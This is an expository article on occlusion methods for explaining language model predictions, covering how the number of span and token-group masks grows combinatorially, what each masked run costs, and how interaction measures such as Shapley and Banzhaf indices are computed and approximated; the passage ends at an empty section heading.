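# Why occluding groups of tokens becomes combinatorially expensive, and how the cost is approximated away

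## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the text

Occlusion explains a machine-learning model's output by hiding part of the input, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. If a classifier rates a film review as positive, but the rating drops sharply when the word "masterpiece" is hidden, that word mattered to the rating. The method only requires running the model on altered inputs, not access to its internal workings. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places occlusion in a family of 26 methods that simulate removing features.

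A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. A span is a run of neighbouring tokens, such as "the most populous county". A token group is any set of tokens, neighbouring or not, such as the first and last words of a page. Predictions often depend on groups, but testing groups by occlusion takes much more computation than testing single tokens because there are so many possible groups.

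### How occlusion works

Anyone using the method first has to choose the unit of text to remove, which can be a token, a word, a phrase or a sentence. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) masks either single words or whole clauses, depending on how fine-grained the explanation should be. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses words for film reviews, and sentences for questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. The number of units is called *n*.

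Next comes a score, a single number that stands for the output. For a classifier the common choice is the logit of the predicted class: the raw number the model computes for that class before it converts its numbers into probabilities. A model that writes text offers no such obvious number. With a sentence missing it may write a different answer altogether, and nobody can subtract one answer from another. The usual fix is to save the answer the model gave to the full text, and then to compute how probable that same answer remains when part of the text is gone. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the log-probability of the saved answer, averaged over its tokens:

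$$\text{score}(x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x')$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the saved answer and $x'$ is the masked text. Kang and colleagues call this quantity the negative log-perplexity. Masking can make the saved answer very improbable, so an interface that returns only the top few candidates for each token may leave some masked inputs without a score.

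Occlusion hides a unit of text, usually by replacing it with a placeholder token, then runs the model on the altered text and subtracts the new score from the original. A mask specifies which units to keep and which to hide. A masked run is one evaluation of the model on one masked input. The number of masked runs is the natural measure of how much computation is needed, since running the model nearly always takes up most of it.

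It helps to treat the score as a function of what stays visible. Let $N$ be the set of all *n* units and $S$ any subset of it. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the units in $S$ are kept. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, illustrate this with the six-word sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original". If $S = \{1,2,5,6\}$, the model receives "The sequel", then two placeholders, then "the original". $S$ always means the kept units in what follows; Kang and colleagues use the letter for the hidden ones, so their formulas need flipping. The occlusion score of unit *i* is then

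$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Scoring every unit takes *n* masked runs plus one run on the full text. For a 300-word review with words as units, that makes 301 runs.

Covert and colleagues characterise every method in their family by three choices: how to remove a unit, what model behaviour to score, and how to summarise the results. Plain occlusion replaces a unit with a fixed neutral value, scores the prediction, and removes units one at a time. When the replacement is fixed, the summary determines how much computation is needed, because it determines which masked inputs the model must be run on. Moving from single units to groups changes only the summary.

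### Origins

The technique began with images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

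Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did the same for language. They erased words, and also single dimensions of word vectors, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that erasing them made the correct label more likely. One was "revelatory", in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The model evidently gave the word its usual weight without accounting for the "flat, but" before it.

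Related pixels are easier to occlude together than related words. The pixels of a dog's face are adjacent, so a single square can cover them all. But words that jointly affect a prediction can be at opposite ends of a document, too far apart for a small sliding window to cover them together.

### Where single-word scores go wrong

Kang and colleagues use the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as their running example. Masking "never" flips the sentiment score from positive to negative, so methods that score single words credit "never" with positive sentiment. They also credit "fails" with positive sentiment, which looks odd because the word usually signals negative sentiment. Some invented scores illustrate what is happening, with the other four words visible throughout.

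| Visible out of "never" and "fails" | Score $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| both | 3 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| neither | 2 |

Hiding "never" lowers the score by 5 points and hiding "fails" lowers it by 4, so occlusion marks both words as strong praise. Hiding both together lowers the score by only 1 point, rather than the 9 points you get by adding the separate effects, because the remaining text ("Her acting to impress") is still mildly favourable.

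Reading the same table from the bottom up, starting with neither word visible, is more informative. Adding only "fails" lowers the score by 4, and adding only "never" lowers it by 3, but adding both raises it by 1. The separate effects sum to −7, so the joint effect is 8 points higher than their sum. This difference is the interaction, the part of a group's joint effect that the effects of its smaller parts do not account for. The order of an interaction is the number of units in it, which is two here.

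Each occlusion score correctly gives the effect of hiding one word while the other stays. Readers go wrong when they treat the scores as properties of the words or add them up. Redundancy produces the reverse error. If a document states a fact twice, hiding either copy may change nothing, so both copies score zero, even though hiding both would change the answer.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on a version of the trolley problem, the ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley, altered to remove the moral ambiguity and make "True" plainly the right answer. The model answered correctly only 8% of the time. SHAP, a popular method that averages each unit's effect over many different masks, singled out individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" had little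 effect. The researchers also looked for interactions and found a strong one among the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. One prompt on one model is weak evidence, and swapping four words will usually disturb a prompt more than swapping one, so a comparison with four other words would have made the result more convincing. Still, the results are consistent with the model having matched the prompt to the familiar dilemma through a combination of words rather than any single one.

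In 2016, Li and colleagues looked for such a group, the smallest set of words whose removal would change a classifier's label. Finding the exact set requires trying all combinations of words, which they called computationally intractable for longer texts, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to find an approximate answer.

### Token scores, token-pair scores and span-pair scores

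Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis*, distinguish explanations that score parts of the input as single tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of spans. In the tasks they study, the input has two parts, and each pair takes one member from each part.

Fact-checking shows why span pairs are useful. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia. One claim is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." Two sentences support it. The first, from the article on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, gives "Rodney King riots" as another name for them and places them in Los Angeles County, California. The second describes Los Angeles County as the country's most populous. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied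 Explanations*, uses this claim to compare the three kinds. The entries below are Sun's illustrations of what each kind might contain, not measurements on a model.

| Kind of explanation | What receives a score | Illustration for the Rodney King claim |
|---|---|---|
| Token | one token | "Rodney"; "California"; "USA" |
| Token pair | two tokens, one from each part | "Rodney" with "Rodney"; "USA" with "California" |
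| Span pair | two spans, one from each part | "Rodney King riots" with "Rodney King riots"; "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County" |

The token list doesn't show which word in the claim the model connected with which word in the evidence. The pair "USA" and "California" shows a connection, but it is hard to see as a reason for anything. The span pair gives a reason that a person can check, which is that the county described in the claim is Los Angeles County.

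In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) define a span as a contiguous stretch of text that carries meaning by itself. For example, the premise "Two women are running" contradicts the hypothesis "Two men are walking" because "two women" conflicts with "two men" and "are running" conflicts with "are walking". They had three annotators mark such pairs of spans in each of 7,071 examples, some from fact-checking and some from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested six fine-tuned language models by hiding the marked spans, or by keeping only those, and compared the effect with that of randomly chosen phrases. The models relied on connections consistent with the ones people had marked, which is some evidence that span pairs correspond to what models use.

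Pairs of spans, one from the claim and one from the evidence, cannot fully explain the verdict on the Rodney King claim. That verdict also depends on a link between two evidence sentences, which both refer to Los Angeles County. Ray Choudhury and colleagues dropped fact-checking examples with more than one evidence sentence because pairs cannot express such links. Thorne and colleagues report that 16.82% of their claims require evidence from several sentences. A complete explanation for such a claim would be a group of three or four spans.

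### Measuring how good an explanation is

Two common tests come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models. Let $E$ be the set of units that an explanation selects, and $v$ the probability of the class the model originally predicted.

Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when the explanation's units are removed, $v(N) - v(N \setminus E)$. A large fall is good because it means the explanation includes units that the prediction depended on.

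Sufficiency is how much $v$ falls when only the explanation's units are kept, $v(N) - v(E)$. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because it means those units alone largely preserve the prediction.

Each of these tests uses only one mask per explanation, so it can miss important effects. In the invented scores above, removing "never" and "fails" together lowers the score by one point out of three. The pair would therefore do poorly on a comprehensiveness test, even though the interaction between the two words is the largest effect in the table.

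Faithfulness R² draws on many masks. It applies to explanations that double as a prediction rule, that is, ones that yield an estimate $\hat v(S)$ of the model's score for any set of kept units:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{S}\big(v(S) - \hat v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_{S}\big(v(S) - \bar v\big)^2}$$

where $\bar v$ is the average score over all masks. The result is the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the explanation does no better than guessing the average every time. The sums run over every possible mask, so in practice researchers estimate R² on a random sample; Kang and colleagues use 10,000 test masks for each input. Single-unit scores can do surprisingly badly on this measure. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues note that SHAP can land below zero, where guessing the average would have been the better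 explanation.

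## Counting the candidate spans and groups

Suppose a fact-checking model reads a 20-token claim and a 20-token evidence sentence, and a researcher wants to use occlusion to find which parts of the two texts act together. Brute force means trying every mask, and the number of masks depends mostly on what a mask may hide. If it may hide at most one span of up to five adjacent tokens in each text, there are 8,281 masks. If the tokens need not be adjacent, there are about 471 million.

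Writers use the phrase "combinatorial explosion" for both spans and groups. Ray Choudhury and colleagues, for example, apply it to occluding groups of tokens to find span interactions. But the two counts grow quite differently, and the growth in the number of spans has little to do with their length.

### One span in each text

A starting point and a length determine a span. In a text of $n$ tokens, a span of length $\ell$ can start in $n-\ell+1$ places, so the number of spans of at most $L$ tokens is

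$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(n-\ell+1)=nL-\frac{L(L-1)}{2}.$$

A text of $n = 20$ tokens has 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 90 contiguous spans of at most $L = 5$ tokens. With no length limit, it has $n(n+1)/2 = 210$. The count grows at most linearly in $L$, and more slowly as $L$ approaches $n$. For example, raising $L$ from 5 to 6 adds 15 spans, and raising it from 19 to 20 adds one.

The same arithmetic applies in named entity recognition, the task of finding names, dates and the like in a text, where some systems classify every possible span. Ji, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Win-Win Cooperation*, calculate that a text of 100 tokens has 5,050 spans, of which only 955 are ten tokens or shorter. They lose very little by ignoring the longer spans, since only 0.04% of the entities in one large dataset are longer than ten tokens. Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*,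 similarly score only runs of neighbouring phrases up to a maximum width, which makes the number of evaluations proportional to the number of phrases.

Each of the two texts can either have one of its 90 spans hidden or keep all its tokens, which makes 91 options per text and 91² = 8,281 masks for the pair. Of these, 8,100 hide a span in both texts, 180 hide a span in only one, and one hides nothing. Computing an interaction requires the last 181 masks too. Without the length limit there are 211² = 44,521 masks, so quadrupling the maximum span length from five tokens to all 20 multiplies the number of masks by only about 5.4.

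A tight limit on span length is hard to justify on short texts. Ray Choudhury and colleagues had people mark two kinds of span, and the larger kind averaged between 2.5 and 6.5 tokens, depending on the dataset and on how the two spans were related. "The most populous county in the USA", from the Rodney King claim, has seven words, so a limit of five would exclude the span that makes the explanation readable. A limit of ten would include it but require 24,336 masks.

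Loose bounds can greatly overstate the number of span pairs. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) state that their method can produce fewer than $m!\,n!$ span pairs from texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens. For two 20-token texts, that bound is about $6\times10^{36}$, but only 210² = 44,100 span pairs exist.

### Several spans in the same text

Some examples need more than one span per text. The Rodney King claim needs at least two spans on the evidence side because its evidence is in two linked sentences.

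To count such masks, look at the boundaries between tokens. A text of 20 tokens has 21 of them, including the one before the first token and the one after the last. Every span runs from one boundary to a later one. Two spans are separate only if at least one visible token stands between them (otherwise they merge into a single longer span), so $k$ separate spans use $2k$ different boundaries. Conversely, any $2k$ boundaries pair off from left to right into exactly one set of $k$ spans. The number of masks that hide exactly $k$ separate spans is therefore the number of ways to choose $2k$ boundaries out of $n+1$:

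$$\binom{n+1}{2k}.$$

Balado and Silvestre (2026) derive the same formula through longer algebra in *Systematic Enumeration of Fundamental Quantities Involving Runs in Binary Strings*, where the binary strings correspond to the masks here.

For 20 tokens, the formula gives 210 masks with one span, 5,985 with two, 54,264 with three and 203,490 with four. The count peaks at 352,716 with five spans, then falls as the spans and the gaps between them fill the text. Only 21 masks have ten spans. Summed over every $k$, the formula gives $2^n$, here 1,048,576, because each token is either visible or hidden. A mask drawn by flipping a coin for each token hides 5.25 separate spans on average, so most of the million masks leave the text badly fragmented.

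Allowing a second span adds far more masks than allowing a longer one. If each text can have up to two spans, still limited to five tokens each, it has 2,766 options instead of 91, and the two texts together have 7,650,756 masks, 924 times as many as before. Allowing up to one span in the claim and up to two in the evidence, as the Rodney King claim requires, still gives 251,706 masks.

### Tokens from anywhere

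If the hidden tokens need not be neighbours, a text of $n$ tokens has $\binom{n}{L}$ groups of exactly $L$ tokens. With 20 tokens, there are 20 single tokens, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, 4,845 groups of four and 15,504 groups of five. Including the option of hiding nothing, there are 21,700 ways to mask one such text and 21,700² = 470,890,000 ways to mask two together.

Here, raising the limit from five tokens to six multiplies the number of masks by 7.8, compared with 1.4 for single spans.

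The two ways of counting are closely related. The boundary formula and the standard identity $\binom{n+1}{2k}=\binom{n}{2k}+\binom{n}{2k-1}$ together give

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n+1}{2i}=\sum_{j=0}^{2k}\binom{n}{j}.$$

There are exactly as many ways to hide up to $k$ spans of any length as there are to hide up to $2k$ tokens from anywhere in the text. For a 20-token text, hiding up to one span and hiding up to two tokens each give 211 options. A span takes two choices, where to start and where to stop, however many tokens lie between, while a scattered group takes a separate choice for every token.

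Sorting the groups of five tokens by how many separate pieces they form shows the same thing. There are $\binom{t-1}{k-1}\binom{n-t+1}{k}$ masks that hide $t$ of $n$ tokens in $k$ pieces, a rule that Fletcher (2025) credits to Sinha and Sinha in *A391450*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The first factor counts the ways to cut the $t$ hidden tokens into $k$ pieces, and the second counts the ways to place those pieces among the visible tokens.

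| Separate pieces | Groups of five tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 480 |
| 3 | 3,360 |
| 4 | 7,280 |
| 5 | 4,368 |

Only 16 of the 15,504 groups, about one in a thousand, are spans. There are so many longer groups because their tokens can be split into more separate pieces.

Most methods for finding interactions work with scattered groups like these. Butler and colleagues observe that most of these methods enumerate every combination of units up to a chosen order, and so scale poorly with $n$. Enumeration is slow even when the number of masked runs is fixed. Kang and colleagues trained every method in their comparison on a fixed number of masks, and the running time of the enumerating methods still rose sharply as $n$ increased, while that of their own method, which does not enumerate, stayed flat. The extra time evidently goes on scoring each candidate group, so a long list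 of candidates adds to the running time separately from the time spent running the model.

### From counts to hours

For easy arithmetic, we assume that one run of the model takes 0.1 seconds, though the actual time varies enormously with the model and the hardware. Trying every mask on the two 20-token texts would then take the following time.

| What a mask may hide in each text | Options per text | Masks | Time at 0.1 s a run |
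|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 21 | 441 | 44 seconds |
| One span of up to 5 tokens | 91 | 8,281 | 14 minutes |
| One span of any length | 211 | 44,521 | 74 minutes |
| Up to two spans of up to 5 tokens | 2,766 | 7,650,756 | 9 days |
| Up to two spans of any length | 6,196 | 38,390,416 | 44 days |
| Up to 5 tokens from anywhere | 21,700 | 470,890,000 | 1.5 years |
| Any tokens at all | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3,500 years |

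An exhaustive search over span pairs is practical for a single short example but not for a whole dataset. At 74 minutes each, a thousand examples would take 51 days.

A nearly exhaustive search over spans has worked on a dataset of that size. In *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) looked for the spans where two sentences differ in meaning. Their method takes every run of words in one sentence, swaps it in for every equally long run in the other, and checks how much each swap raises the similarity of the two sentences. It replaces spans instead of hiding them, but the counting is much the same. Two 11-word sentences, about the average length in their data, allow 506 swaps. One of their models, with 109 million parameters, processed all 1,000 sentence pairs in 11.28 minutes on a single graphics card. That is roughly a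 millisecond per swap, a hundred times faster than the table assumes.

Faster hardware cuts the search time by a fixed factor, but longer texts soon cancel the gain. If each run took a millisecond, the search over scattered groups of up to five tokens would drop from a year and a half to five and a half days. Doubling both texts to 40 tokens would multiply the number of masks by 1,227 and raise the time to 18 years. For single spans of up to five tokens, the same doubling multiplies the count by 4.4.

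### What one run costs

Runs also take more computation as models and texts grow. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the common estimate that a model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations per token. By that estimate, a 70-billion-parameter model needs nearly nine times as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter one on the same text.

The estimate leaves out some of the work of attention, the mechanism through which a model relates each token to the others. *Dripper* (2025) includes it, giving a cost for reading $n$ tokens of roughly

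$$2Pn+4\lambda d n^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of layers in the model and $d$ is the length of the vector that represents each token. (The $n$ here counts every token the model reads, including instructions, whatever units the masks use.) With the usual approximation $P\approx12\lambda d^2$, the second term overtakes the first when $n=6d$.

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) lists 32 layers and $d=4096$ for a model of about 7 billion parameters. In such a model, the quadratic term equals the linear term at about 24,600 tokens. At 1,000 tokens the quadratic term accounts for 4% of the compute, so doubling the text roughly doubles the compute per run. At 100,000 tokens it accounts for 80%, and one run takes 487 times as much compute as at 1,000 tokens.

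A longer text therefore requires both more runs and more computation per run. Liu and colleagues estimate that even when pieces of a text are removed one at a time, the computation grows with the square of the number of pieces. For span pairs of any length, going from two 20-token texts to two 40-token texts requires 15 times as many masks, and each mask takes about twice as much computation to run, so the total is about 30 times as large.

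Some of that work is redundant in a model that reads strictly from left to right. Its computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so masked inputs that begin the same way can share the computation for their common beginning. Liu and colleagues calculate that this saves about half the computation needed to remove each piece in turn. The saving doesn't apply to models that read in both directions, such as the six that Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested, and halving the computation would still leave all the slow rows in the table impractical.

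### When length is the exponent

In a text of $n$ tokens, a span of up to $L$ tokens has at most $n$ starting points and $L$ lengths, so there are at most $(nL)^k$ arrangements of $k$ spans. For fixed $k$, this bound is polynomial in $n$ and $L$. With one span in each of two texts, the number of possible masks grows no faster than $L^2$ and stops growing once $L$ reaches the length of the longer text.

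If $k$ is free to grow, the count is exponential in $n$, even when every hidden span is a single token and no two hidden tokens are adjacent. Balado and Silvestre point out that the number of such masks is a Fibonacci number. For 20 tokens it is 17,711, and each additional token multiplies it by about 1.6.

For scattered groups of $L$ tokens, $\binom{n}{L}$ is close to $n^L/L!$ when $L$ is small compared with $n$. This is polynomial in $n$ for fixed $L$, but choosing a group of five in each of two texts already gives a polynomial of degree ten. The count becomes exponential when the groups grow along with the text. There are 184,756 ways to hide exactly half of a 20-token text and about 138 billion ways to hide half of a 40-token text.

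The number of masks grows combinatorially with text length only when the hidden tokens don't have to be adjacent and their number can increase. A search for one span in the claim and one in the evidence doesn't meet these conditions, as long as it treats each span as a single unit and doesn't measure interactions between the tokens inside it.

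## What it costs to measure one joint effect

Once a researcher has picked a group of tokens, measuring the effect of hiding it is cheap. Hiding a group $G$ lowers the score by

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus G),$$

which takes one masked run beyond the run on the full text, however large the group is. But this joint drop doesn't show whether the members of the group act together. Two independent words, one worth 2 points and the other 3, have a joint drop of 5. So do two words that add 5 points together and nothing separately. Telling these cases apart takes more runs.

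### The interaction of two spans

For two spans $A$ and $B$, the interaction is

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus A)-v(N\setminus B)+v(N\setminus (A\cup B)).$$

The first two terms give the effect of $A$ when $B$ is visible. The other two subtract the effect of $A$ when $B$ is hidden. The interaction is therefore how much the presence of $B$ changes the effect of $A$. Swapping the two spans gives the same number. The signs follow inclusion-exclusion, which adds back whatever it subtracted twice. Whatever the rest of the text contributes independently appears in all four scores and cancels out.

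The invented scores for "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress" give

$$3-(-2)-(-1)+2=8,$$

the same 8 points as before. Redundancy gives a negative result. If the score is 5 with at least one copy of a repeated fact visible and 0 with neither, the interaction of the two copies is 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5.

The number of scores needed doesn't depend on how long the spans are. Measuring the joint effect of "The most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County" takes four scores, the same as for two single words.

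### Larger groups

The Rodney King claim needs at least three spans. To get the interaction of three spans, a researcher measures the interaction of two of them with the third visible, measures it again with the third hidden, and subtracts. That takes eight scores, and each further span doubles the number. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use the general formula, called the discrete derivative:

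$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

Here $S$ is the group under study, $T$ is the set of other units that stay visible, and $|S|$ is the number of units in $S$. The sum runs over every subset $L$ of the group, so a group of $k$ units requires $2^k$ scores, or 1,024 for a group of ten. With $k=2$ and everything else visible, the formula reduces to the one for two spans.

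Adding up so many scores also magnifies errors. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* that small fluctuations in a model's output can significantly distort interactions, especially those of high order. If the errors in the scores are independent and of similar size, the error in the interaction is $2^{k/2}$ times as large as the error in one score, which is twice as large for a pair and 32 times for a group of ten.

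### Sharing runs between groups

A run made for one group can often be reused for others. Computing every interaction from scratch for the 8,100 pairs of short spans in two 20-token texts would take 32,400 runs. But $v(N)$ is the same for every pair, and the score without a given span is the same for all 90 pairs that include it. Storing the scores reduces the total to the 8,281 masks already counted, just over one per pair.

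The same saving applies to scattered groups. After running every mask that hides fewer than $k$ units, a researcher can get the interaction of any group of $k$ units with one more run that hides the whole group. In a 20-token text, all 190 pairs take 211 runs, and the 1,140 triples take one extra run each. A single large group needs many runs because the number doubles with each added unit, but in a complete survey of small groups, the total depends almost entirely on how many groups there are.

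Measuring every interaction between the tokens inside a span of $L$ tokens takes $2^L$ runs, one for each choice of which tokens to hide while the rest of the text stays visible. For the seven words of "the most populous county in the USA", 128 runs yield the interactions of 21 pairs, 35 triples and 64 larger groups. Adding the three words of "Los Angeles County" raises the number of runs to 1,024, compared with four when each span is treated as a single unit. The interaction of all ten words depends on all 1,024 scores, so it can't be calculated if any run is skipped, unless the researcher assumes something about the model.

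### The answer depends on what else is visible

So far the rest of the text has stayed visible, but the interaction of two words can change when other words are hidden. Suppose "Her" and "to" always stay visible, so masks can hide only the other four words of the review sentence. The interactions below are invented, except for the 8 in the last row, which was calculated above.

| Visible out of "acting" and "impress" | Interaction of "never" and "fails" |
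|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| "acting" only | 1 |
| "impress" only | 2 |
| both | 8 |

There are several ways to turn these four numbers into one. The Möbius coefficient is simply the top row, the discrete derivative with every other unit hidden:

$$m(S)=\Delta_S v(\varnothing)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

It takes only $2^k$ scores, and adding up the coefficients $m(L)$ for every subset $L$ of the units visible under a mask, including the empty set, gives exactly the model's score for that mask. But the coefficient for a pair comes from a text with almost nothing in it, which is unlike anything the model normally reads.

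The Banzhaf interaction is the plain average of the discrete derivative over every set of other units that could be visible:

$$I^{\text{Banzhaf}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{1}{2^{\,n-k}}\,\Delta_S v(T).$$

In the example it is (1 + 1 + 2 + 8)/4 = 3. The Shapley interaction is also an average, but it first gives equal weight to each possible number of visible units, and then divides that weight equally among the sets of that size:

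$$I^{\text{Shapley}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{1}{(n-k+1)\binom{n-k}{|T|}}\,\Delta_S v(T).$$

The top and bottom rows of the table each get a weight of 1/3, and the middle rows get 1/6 each, so the result is 3.5.

Computing these averages exactly takes $2^k\times 2^{n-k}=2^n$ scores. There are $2^{n-k}$ sets of units outside the group, and each takes $2^k$ scores. No score is counted twice, because each mask splits in only one way into a part inside the group and a part outside it. An exact Shapley interaction for one pair of tokens in a 20-token text therefore takes 1,048,576 runs, while the pair's interaction in the full text takes four. The same runs are enough to compute every other interaction in the text. Thies and colleagues compute exact values by exhaustive evaluation only up to 25 units, which takes 33.6 million evaluations. For longer inputs, researchers usually estimate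 the averages from a sample of masks.

The two averages can differ considerably in longer texts. For a pair in a 20-token text, the 18 other tokens form 262,144 possible visible sets. The Banzhaf interaction weights these sets equally, so 90% of the weight falls on sets of 6 to 12 tokens, which leave the text mostly in fragments. The set of all 18, which leaves the text complete, gets a weight of 1 in 262,144, compared with 1 in 19 under the Shapley weights.

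Möbius coefficients show how much of each larger interaction the averages include. In the example, the coefficient is 1 for "never" and "fails", 0 when "acting" is added, 1 when "impress" is added instead, and 6 for all four words. These add up to the 8 points measured in the full text, so most of the apparent pair interaction comes from all four words together. Thies and colleagues give the weights for rewriting both averages as sums of Möbius coefficients. If $t$ is the number of units in a larger group, the pair's Banzhaf interaction includes $1/2^{t-2}$ of that group's coefficient, and its Shapley interaction includes $1/(t-1)$. The Banzhaf interaction therefore includes 1.5 of the four-word group's 6 points, and the Shapley interaction includes 2.

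### Stopping at a maximum order

People usually want a short list, such as all single words and pairs, rather than interactions of every size. If a list of Shapley interactions stops at pairs, its values generally don't add up to the model's score on the full text minus its score with everything hidden. Two later definitions make the values add up to this difference, but they divide the larger interactions among the listed terms in different ways.

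The Shapley-Taylor index (Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, 2020) requires that larger interactions affect only the highest order on the list. If the list stops at pairs, single words keep their Möbius coefficients, and each larger interaction is split equally among the pairs it contains. A group of three contains three pairs and a group of four contains six, so the pair "never" and "fails" gets 1 + 1/3 + 6/6, or about 2.3.

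Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar introduced in 2023, instead chooses the list that best predicts the model's scores. It fits all the values together by weighted least squares over every mask, and the fit must match the score exactly when everything is visible and when everything is hidden. Masks that hide very little or nearly everything get the most weight. Larger interactions can then change the values for single words as well as for pairs. In the example, the pair gets 3.3.

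| Measure | Value for "never" and "fails" |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the full text | 8 |
| Möbius coefficient | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 3 |
| Shapley interaction | 3.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 2.3 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 3.3 |

All six values describe the same model and sentence. The 8 is the natural choice for someone asking what happened in the text as written, and Faith-Shap suits someone who wants a short rule for predicting masked outputs. An "interaction score" is hard to interpret unless the report names the measure.

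Even when the order is capped at $k$, the list grows roughly as $n^k/k!$, as the number of scattered groups does. A 300-word review has 45,150 single words and pairs. Including triples raises the count to 4.5 million, and groups of four raise it to 335 million.

### Running every mask on about ten words

Several studies from 2026 run all $2^n$ masks on inputs cut down to a few units. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how open models of up to about 14 billion parameters predict the next token, using 20 sentence beginnings from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. They chose ten words in each prompt and ran the model on all 1,024 masks of those words.

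They describe the results with two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction adds its effect to the score only when all its words are visible, so it behaves like a Möbius coefficient. An OR interaction adds its effect when at least one of its words is visible, which makes redundancy much shorter to describe. If a prompt contains the same clue in five places and any one of them is enough, describing this takes 31 nonzero Möbius coefficients but only one OR interaction.

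To find both kinds, Lou and colleagues split each score into two parts, $v(S)=v_{\text{and}}(S)+v_{\text{or}}(S)$, and calculate

$$I_{\text{and}}(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v_{\text{and}}(L),$$

$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v_{\text{or}}(N\setminus L).$$

For a pair, the OR formula is the four-score interaction from the start of this section with its sign reversed. AND effects are therefore computed from inputs where all words outside the group are hidden, and OR effects from inputs where they are all visible.

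The model's output doesn't determine how to split the scores, so the researchers choose the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all the effects, which pushes most of them towards zero. They also allow each score a noise correction of at most 1% of the difference between the scores with all ten words visible and with all ten hidden. Fitting the split takes 30 to 60 seconds per prompt on top of the masked runs.

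Lou and colleagues report that a prompt typically has only 50 to 150 strong interactions. For ten words, that would be 2% to 7% of the 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions. Zhang and colleagues, who tracked interactions while fine-tuning language models, give the same range and credit it to earlier work. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's scores with little error across all masks of a multiple-choice question.

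This is good evidence of sparsity on short inputs, though some of it is weaker than it looks. The formulas guarantee that the complete set of interactions matches the scores of any model, so the informative result is that a small fraction of the interactions nearly matches them too. The fitting procedure favours sparse answers, but it can't explain the whole result, because with twice as many effects as scores, it guarantees only that about half of the effects can be zero.

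The number of strong interactions also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. When Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models, they counted 2 to 22 interactions that both models shared and 58 to 78 that they didn't. The ends of these ranges add up to 80 (2 + 78 and 22 + 58), which suggests that they kept a fixed number of interactions per prompt. If so, these counts don't independently confirm the range of 50 to 150. Lou and colleagues regard most of the unshared interactions as noise because their positive and negative effects largely cancel out. The number of meaningful interactions may therefore be smaller.

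There is also a mathematical argument for sparsity, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. It assumes that the model has no interactions above some maximum order, that its average score rises as more units become visible, and that the average doesn't fall too steeply as units disappear. The assumption about order rules out most of the $2^n$ possible interactions. Whether it holds for a given model and a long document is an empirical question, but there are too many masks to settle it by running them all.

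### How the studies shortened their inputs

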